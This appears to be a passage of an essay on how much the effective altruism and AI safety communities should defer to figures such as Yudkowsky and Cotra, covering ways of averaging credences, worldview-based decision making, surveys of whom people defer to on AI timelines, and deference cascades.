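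Garfinkel thought people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, partly because they have had longer to think. But a pioneer may be attached to the theory, and may have accepted it early because they were too quick to feel sure. People who accept a theory later have at least shown that they can change their minds. His example was Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed the risk from AI, later took it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had dismissed it.

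Ngo's best evidence for Yudkowsky was that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Ngo found this more compelling than anything in Garfinkel's essay, but Garfinkel wasn't convinced. The shift supports Yudkowsky only if his arguments or later events changed people's minds. If people moved because they trusted him, treating the shift as confirmation counts his opinion twice.

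Garfinkel also did not think that Yudkowsky's influence was itself a reason to defer to him. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written all his work but published none of it, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but his judgement would be just as good.

Garfinkel is right on his own question of whose probability to borrow. Ngo's case is better as advice on what to read. Another commenter combined the two views. He thought Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, though he later put Bostrom slightly ahead. He advised readers to take the thought that "we're probably doomed" from Yudkowsky, but not the 99% probability.

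### When a factor of two matters

Rohin Shah thought Ngo's position suited researchers, whose job is to come up with ideas, but that people who have to make decisions now, such as funders choosing between AI and biosecurity, need the numbers. Ngo replied that few decisions are both that simple and that sensitive to a number. Suppose Yudkowsky's credences on his biggest claims are twice what they should be, so that his 90% should be 45%. That would badly hurt his score for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. But Ngo argued that in a field as uncertain as alignment, doubling or halving the estimated value of a grant should rarely change the decision.

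A third commenter objected that a factor of two is crucial when every option could backfire, as in nuclear policy, where any strategy might lead to war. Ngo hadn't thought much about nuclear policy, but he doubted that altruists working on alignment should spend their time on anything whose expected benefits were less than twice its expected harms.

Shah answered that his disagreements with Yudkowsky were far larger than that. Work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone. If doom from AI is 99.99% likely, the work keeps only a ten-thousandth of its value. Shah put the chance of doom below 50%, so by his estimate it keeps more than half.

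He also considered a hypothetical organisation to fix Yudkowsky's health problems. From second-hand reports, he guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce extinction risk by perhaps ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field, fully funded, could reduce it by at most 0.01 points. On those figures, helping Yudkowsky is 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah thought it was ten to a hundred times less important.

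Ngo found these numbers wild. His main objection was that Shah was borrowing Yudkowsky's opinions one at a time. It makes no sense, he argued, to adopt Yudkowsky's estimate of how important AI is without his very low estimate of how much good more money would do. He then made his own calculation for the health organisation. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research were true, and that Yudkowsky would give them 90% and he himself 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and giving the result a deference weight (a share of influence) of 0.3, produces:

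0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

Someone who gave Yudkowsky almost no weight would get about 0.1, so deferring to him only doubles the organisation's value.

Ngo compared one project with itself under two levels of deference to Yudkowsky, which Shah called "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". Shah's objection is sound, because a funder has to compare the project with other projects, and deferring to Yudkowsky lowers the value of many of those too. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming charities are right and another is 50% sure. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but a donor can't learn from that how deworming compares with giving poor people cash. But Shah's factor of 10,000 applies only to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's figure outright. People who defer partially need a rule for combining his view with others.

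### Two ways of averaging

Suppose a newcomer gives a weight of 0.3 to an expert who puts the probability of doom at 99.99% and 0.7 to one who puts it at 50%. If she averages the probabilities, the chance of no doom is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%.

She could average log odds instead. The odds are the chance of doom divided by the chance of no doom, which gives 9,999 to 1 for the first expert and 1 to 1 for the second. Their natural logarithms are about 9.21 and 0, and the weighted average is 2.76. Converting back gives odds of about 16 to 1, so the chance of no doom is about 6%. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

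| Weight on the 99.99% view | Chance of no doom, averaging probabilities | Chance of no doom, averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1% |

Changing the rule at a weight of 0.3 makes a bigger difference than raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 while averaging probabilities. At that weight of 0.3, the value of work on pandemics falls by a factor of about 3 under the first rule and 17 under the second, both far below 10,000.

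The averaging rule also determines how much overconfidence matters. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate of the chance of doom was around 95%, because he gives figures like 99.99% for the chance "without miracles". If the newcomer replaces 99.99% with 95% and keeps the weight at 0.3, averaging probabilities raises the chance of no doom only from 35% to 36.5%, while averaging log odds raises it from 6% to 29%. So Ngo's claim that exact credences matter little is true if the newcomer averages probabilities, but badly wrong if they average log odds.

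Averaging probabilities makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two experts has the right picture but doesn't know which. However sure the first expert is, the second still contributes a 35% chance of survival. Averaging log odds lets a very confident expert dominate the result, and one who was 100% certain would determine it entirely at any weight above zero. That might be reasonable if extreme confidence usually came from extra knowledge, but a newcomer who suspects Yudkowsky of overconfidence should average the probabilities.

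### Combining advice instead of credences

Richard Ngo's own solution was to stop combining credences. He set out the idea in full in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), published the month after Garfinkel's essay. He uses "worldview" to mean any outlook with its own opinions about the world, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's perspective. The usual method is to judge how accurate each worldview is, average their credences, and then decide what to do. Ngo would instead work out what each worldview recommends, judge how useful its advice is, and combine the recommendations.

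His example is a student thinking of applying to MIT. One worldview implies that she will probably get in and then regret going. The other implies that she will almost certainly be rejected, but would be happy there. On either worldview, she shouldn't put much effort into applying. But if she averages the two worldviews' predictions about admission, and separately those about happiness, she seems to have a fair chance of a fairly good outcome. To use invented numbers, suppose the first worldview gives her a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if admitted, and the second gives her 10% and 90%. Each implies a 9% chance that she gets in and is happy. If she averages the predictions first, she gets 50% for admission and 50% for happiness, which implies a 25% chance of both.

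The example doesn't show that combining probabilities is a mistake. If the student averages the two probabilities for the whole outcome, getting in and being happy, she gets 9%, as she should. Ngo anticipated a reply like this and argued that in practice people mostly combine views question by question, citing Garfinkel as an example. He added that worldviews with different values have no common scale for comparing their estimates, and that a worldview on which the stakes are astronomical could end up determining every decision. These are better reasons for his approach than the student's case.

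To combine recommendations, Ngo imagined a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate whose number of votes depends on the worldview's weight. Delegates use their votes on the decisions they care about most and give way on the rest. Yudkowsky's delegate, whose worldview Ngo gave a credence of 15% or 20%, might not get to move all the biosecurity money to AI, but could win some say over what promising new researchers read. Ngo found it ironic that working out how much to defer to Yudkowsky required a theory of idealised cooperation, since Yudkowsky was probably the person he trusted most on that subject.

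A person can make accurate predictions and still give poor advice. Ngo's example was an imaginary version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but also believes that individuals can't affect the future. Shah thought the parliament could handle this case without judging advice separately, because such a delegate would have many votes and no reason to use them. Ngo pointed out that if this Kurzweil preferred one policy even slightly, he would put all his votes behind it.

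Shah restated the proposal as three steps: choose a panel of people, give each a weight, and divide resources among the policies they recommend. He thought this was reasonable, and agreed that most of his earlier calculations made little sense under it. But the weights still mattered, because cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves 20% of the resources.

Ngo expected trading between worldviews to soften the effects of such changes in weight. Shah disagreed, because every worldview needs money and people, and what one gains another loses. Ngo then said that the change would make little difference to alignment funding, since nobody at the time (2022) knew how to use more money. Shah answered that raising a weight from 10% to 20% could still double the share of newcomers whom the community sends to fellowships at MIRI, and would change how the community used its political influence. Shah's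 point holds because, although bargaining can prevent waste, two research programmes can't have the same person.

### What to judge people by

Shah and Ngo also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ideally a person's weight would depend on how much good their advice will do, but nobody can observe that in advance. Shah gave three substitutes scores out of ten, and Ngo gave his own scores for two of them.

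| Substitute | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link to future impact (Shah) | Link to future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of outlook | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Probable effects of past advice | 1 | 7 | No score |

Ngo valued coherence because he thought the largest achievements often need a strong, unified view. Shah replied that nearly everyone considered an expert is already coherent, and that plenty of popular science books are coherent and wrong. Ngo thought experts were coherent only on conventional topics. He recalled an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen named banning alcohol as the most valuable cause, apparently based on personal intuitions.

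Ngo considered Yudkowsky's past advice an easy case, because its main effect was to get people working on technical alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that the effect was probably good overall but found it hard to measure. Several machine learning researchers had mentioned "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky" to him, so Yudkowsky may have put some people off the subject. Bostrom might have published *Superintelligence* without Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric might have drawn people to the wrong problems.

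By the end, Shah and Ngo had come closer to agreeing on how Garfinkel's kind of evidence should be used. Shah agreed that getting the direction of events right was a better sign than precise calibration, and said nobody should choose whom to trust by calculating a Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts. Ngo was happy for people to study the accuracy of someone's past beliefs, as long as they remembered that it was a proxy for the quality of that person's advice. On that view, Yudkowsky's failed predictions are legitimate evidence. The nanotechnology forecast is still the most damaging of them, because Yudkowsky acted on it.

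Ngo admitted that advice is harder to judge than predictions, since someone who receives advice about a dozen careers usually follows only one of them. He also considered the more basic objection that delegates have to understand one another to bargain well, while the scheme is meant for people who can't understand the competing worldviews well enough to merge them. He answered that people find compromises, such as splitting a budget, intuitive even when they can't calculate the best deal.

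One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, called the approach "totally the wrong direction". He argued that each worldview makes strong predictions about a few things and weak ones about everything else. On most questions, he said, at most one worldview is much help, so people can combine them by finding out where each applies. Ngo replied that he had described an extreme case, in which people are almost unable to resolve their disagreement.

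A newcomer to AI safety is rarely in that position. She may be unable to judge whether doom is 50% or 99.99% likely, but she can learn that the two experts disagree about, for example, how suddenly AI will improve, and can give each a different weight on that question than on others. Yudkowsky's early errors about dates should lower his weight on dates more than on whether a capable AI would pursue goals its makers didn't intend, because on that question the errors are evidence only that he tends to be too sure.

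## Whether effective altruists and AI safety researchers defer too much

### Stanford in 2015 and student groups in 2020

Most claims about how much effective altruists defer rest on someone's memory of the people around them. Shlegeris suspected that deference had increased since 2015 and 2016, when he was close to Stanford University's effective altruism club. Its members argued at length about which causes mattered most and by default doubted what the movement's organisations told them. They didn't know whether to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, an animal charity or MIRI, and the organisations disagreed so much that some had to be wrong. The student members Shlegeris met in 2020 seemed less sceptical. He attributed much of this to the movement's more consistent presentation of itself, with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, clearly dominant by then.

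David Moss, who studies the effective altruism community, agreed that something had changed, but doubted that people had become more willing to defer. He thought most of the earlier members would have adopted a consensus if there had been one. In his view, many did defer, but to different authorities. Some looked to GiveWell, which recommends charities, and regarded MIRI as a crazy fringe. By 2020 everyone could see what the official view was, so deference to it was easier to notice.

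Shlegeris answered by pointing to AI safety, where people disagree about which problems matter and how to work on them. He found them much less inclined to argue about these questions than his friends at Stanford had been. This case is a good test of Moss's explanation, which implies that people should still argue wherever the experts are divided. But the comparison isn't fair, because Shlegeris was among friends in 2015 and by 2020 was an established researcher running workshops, so students may have hidden their doubts from him. Noah Birnbaum, commenting in 2025, found a healthy level of scepticism at the University of Chicago, but wondered whether he was just judging by his own habits.

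Moss also thought that jobs, grants and social approval depended heavily on agreeing with senior people or visibly deferring to them, even though many of those people said they wanted more independent thinking. Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring* (2022) distinguishes epistemic deferring, which is adopting a view because someone else probably knows better, from deferring to authority, which is going along because others expect it. Groups need deference to authority to coordinate, but it causes trouble when a grant applicant repeats a funder's forecast to please the funder and everyone else counts her as one more person who believes it.

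Yudkowsky (2025) gives a similar account in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that two reports represented the funder's outlook and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. One was by Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI was about 2050. The other, by Joe Carlsmith, put the existential risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of doom had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

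Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied by describing an exercise he had run in 2017 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants plotted their own forecasts for AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, without seeing each other's. Their eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford's effective altruists shared Open Philanthropy's long timelines, but it doesn't show that anyone with a shorter timeline decided where the money went, which was what Yudkowsky had asked.

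If funding does reward agreement, Ngo's point that members can't see the errors they share becomes more serious. Another commenter suggested that the movement might accept this risk, as a startup does, since the world can back many movements. Ngo replied that a startup with a bad idea fails, whereas a mistaken movement can keep attracting resources and using them for the wrong thing.

### Whom people defer to on timelines

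In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted dates for advanced AI had worked them out themselves. If all the dates came from the same ten people or so, and everyone treated them as independent, the community would become far too confident. Clarke invited users of the EA Forum and LessWrong to say whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines.

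*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of the 91 people who responded in October 2022. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own independent impressions, each given at least twice as often as any answer below them. Daniel Kokotajlo (an AI forecaster), Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. When Clarke gave more points to first choices than to second and third choices, the order changed slightly but these groups stayed the same.

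The people named have less varied views than it might appear. Clarke thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions, and grouped them in a single Open Philanthropy cluster.

Four months after *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* appeared, respondents to the survey about AI timelines named Cotra at least twice as often as Yudkowsky. This is only weak evidence that Garfinkel was worrying about the wrong person. Yudkowsky mostly declines to give dates, and people could easily take their timelines from Cotra and their probability of doom from Yudkowsky.

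Clarke warned that the volunteers probably didn't represent forum users, let alone everyone whose decisions depend on timelines. The survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each person's views, and they may have disagreed about how thoroughly they had to check a view before counting it as their own. One commenter thought the results might show only whom people *claim* to defer to, because it is embarrassing to admit to having no inside view.

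The survey probably understates deference, because it records only the person each respondent deferred to directly. Clarke suspected that some of the less frequently named people were themselves deferring to people in the main clusters. A respondent who named one of them makes the answers look more varied, even if the forecast originally came from Cotra. Some of the people who named themselves may also have been deferring without knowing it. Emrik, commenting on Clarke's earlier post, observed that a person who hears technical reasons for a forecast may think she is weighing them when she is just trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted doing this "loads".

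A deference cascade can make people too confident, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a claim starts at odds of 1 to 6, and Bob finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. His odds become 3 to 6, a probability of 33%. Ann and Dana adopt his figure and repeat it without mentioning him. Carl hears all three and assumes that each found separate evidence of the same strength, so he multiplies the starting odds by three for each of them. He gets 27 to 6, or 82%, when the evidence supports only 33%.

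Evan Gaensbauer, another commenter, seems to have come across a real cascade in 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, citing smart people they trusted. He pressed a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, but the dozen people had added no evidence beyond Hassabis's word.

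Around the start of 2025, Cotra wrote that she herself now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to other engineers at Redwood and at METR, which evaluates AI systems. She explained that they understood the conceptual arguments as deeply as she did and had much more hands-on experience, while she still didn't use AI regularly in her work. AI agents had also improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks lasting a few hours.

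Redwood is Shlegeris's organisation, so anyone still deferring to Cotra in 2025 was partly deferring to his colleagues. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gives powerful AI by that date a chance of about 6%, thanks Cotra, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo among others for comments or discussion. Such discussion isn't deference and may well improve a forecast, but a newcomer who checked these people against each other would not be getting independent opinions. Cotra at least did what Clarke had asked for by saying whom she trusted and why, so her followers could go to the engineers directly.

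People who borrow a forecast can also lose track of what it predicts. Yudkowsky described Cotra's 2020 report as a forecast of AGI. Matthew Barnett pointed out in reply that the report was about software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year, and said that a median of about 2050 for that was still reasonable. Someone who had borrowed only the date couldn't tell whether new AI systems had proved it wrong.

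### Deferring to the best thinker available

TsviBT (2025), who has mentored many newcomers to the field, argues in *The problem of graceful deference* that deference causes trouble even when people choose the right person. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI, yet believes that people who followed Yudkowsky put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. They all made the same mistake because they were relying on the same judgement.

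TsviBT was one of them. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, he gave a long explanation about the design of possible agents. He now wishes he had begun with "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". People could then have questioned Yudkowsky's reasons instead of what looked like a consensus. He thinks the same about the widespread belief that AGI is less than a decade away, which he considered somewhat overconfident. The acceleration of AI research in 2026 has made that belief look better, but fewer people may have reached it independently than it seems.

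Wei Dai, who has debated these questions with Yudkowsky's circle for many years, replied that Yudkowsky had made serious strategic errors that seemed obvious at the time. According to Dai, Yudkowsky aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to join the race. He believed that a small team could win the race while also solving the safety problems, overestimated how quickly progress on those problems would come, and neglected dangers other than a takeover by misaligned AI. He also wrote very confidently without explicitly discouraging the deference that resulted. Dai had argued against these positions when Yudkowsky held them, and thought that people planning a whole career in the field could have studied the strategic questions first.

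TsviBT answered that each of those questions could take up a career, and that a young person starting out can't master them all. He also thought that someone can be the best thinker available and still receive too much deference. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the considerations that bear on strategy, but that people had wrongly trusted him to choose the strategy as well. TsviBT rejected this distinction, partly because he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to make social victory possible, by drawing so many people to the problem.

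TsviBT accused Dai of inventing a disagreement, but Dai had found a real weakness in the essay. The essay claims that people could have avoided the correlated failure by saying that they were deferring, even if they deferred just as much. But if everyone in 2016 had openly said that they studied decision theory because of Yudkowsky, they would all still have been studying it. Openness makes it easier to find the person whose reasoning needs checking, but somebody still has to check it, and when Dai did, it made little difference to what people worked on.

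Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he doesn't want followers. In his June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he wrote that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken, and that the field needed people who could have written the essay themselves, unprompted. One defender concluded that if everybody defers to Yudkowsky, progress depends on what he alone can work out, which in his view means everybody dies. In "Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs", Yudkowsky also asked readers to challenge his account of the funder, because he felt guilty about repeating it in private where nobody could refute it.

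A critic objected that a writer who presents himself as the only responsible adult in effect tells readers to defer to him. Yudkowsky plainly asks for independent thinkers, so it would be unfair to say he wanted disciples in 2022. But Dai was complaining about earlier years, when people were choosing their research. A request for independence also does little to offset a confident style.

### How much to defer, and how to do it openly

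Joey Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, argues that people should defer less as they learn more. He thinks it is ideal for a newcomer who has read one book and has little time to give a tenth of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends. He then imagines a woman who has worked in the movement for years and knows of opportunities that most effective altruists have missed. She spends dozens of hours looking into a couple of them, then splits her donation evenly between the movement's own funds because the grantmakers have more experience. Savoie considers this a real loss because she could have been a grantmaker herself.

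Kokotajlo asked what Savoie was comparing the movement with. He said that, in his experience, graduate students and law students may defer just as much but are less likely to say so. Another commenter replied that effective altruists should be compared with the standards they set themselves. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought that effective altruists should on the whole defer less, especially about AI timelines.

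Stefan Schubert, by contrast, thought that many effective altruists defer too little, because people naturally overrate their own beliefs and should give other people's beliefs the same weight when deciding what to do. Savoie replied that experienced people had advised against both Charity Entrepreneurship, which he helped to found, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that both had proved enormously valuable. FTX collapsed five months later and its founder went to prison for fraud, so that example now supports Schubert's view.

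Emrik showed why giving each person's view equal weight can be the wrong rule. Suppose two equally rational people start at odds of 1 to 6 and then find separate evidence. One reaches 2 to 1 and the other 1 to 2. Splitting the difference would leave them at about 50%. But the second person's evidence must have tripled her odds, so the first should triple his own to 6 to 1, or 86%. He should become more confident after hearing from someone who is less confident than he is. If her evidence was the same as his, however, he shouldn't change his odds. He can't tell which case he is in from the stated probabilities alone, so he needs to know where she started and what evidence she has seen.

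That is the best argument for saying where an opinion comes from. Clarke suggests that someone who borrows Cotra's dates should say so and explain why, for example that Cotra appears to have studied the question more than anyone else. TsviBT's sequel, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), adds that someone challenged on a borrowed belief can direct the challenger to its source and say what would make her stop trusting that source. The leaders then have to do more of the debating. Naming the source takes little effort and would have saved Carl from his error. But it works only if people cooperate, and Gaensbauer found that many wouldn't say whom they deferred to even when he asked.

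TsviBT also advises people who take others' opinions into account to share their independent impressions as well, so that listeners can combine them, as in Ord's exercise. This is hard, and Emrik doubted that people can keep their independent impressions separate from their adjusted opinions for long, because each influences the other. An independent impression is most useful if people write it down before they hear anyone else's.

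Neither habit produces new ideas, so Emrik, replying to Savoie, proposed dividing the work. In this scheme, people who allocate money should defer whenever someone else probably knows better, because their decisions depend on accurate beliefs. Explorers should deliberately search where others aren't looking, and needn't be right about what everyone already knows. Forecasters should produce estimates that others can safely rely on. A funder's opinion would be a poor one to defer to, because it already reflects so many other people's opinions. A commenter on TsviBT's earlier *Dangers of deference* (2022) suggested that explorers should defer mainly about what is worth investigating, and then investigate it for themselves.

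Savoie's rule bases how much someone should defer on their experience, while Emrik's bases it on their job. The rules conflict for an experienced funder, who should defer less under Savoie's rule but readily under Emrik's. Emrik's rule better fits the failure TsviBT describes, because the field had plenty of experienced people in 2016 but too few of them were looking for alternatives to Yudkowsky's strategy.

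People can explore without mastering the field. *11 ways to be less deferential* (2026) advises them to accept their ignorance and form views anyway, since nobody can keep up with the news about AI, and stating a guess for others to correct is often quicker than reading everything first. It recommends starting with broad questions, such as whether people should be stopping AI, which need little technical detail and which the author thinks the field neglects. This risks producing cranks, as the author half admits. The risk is smaller for a newcomer who presents her view as a guess and still defers when she has to act.
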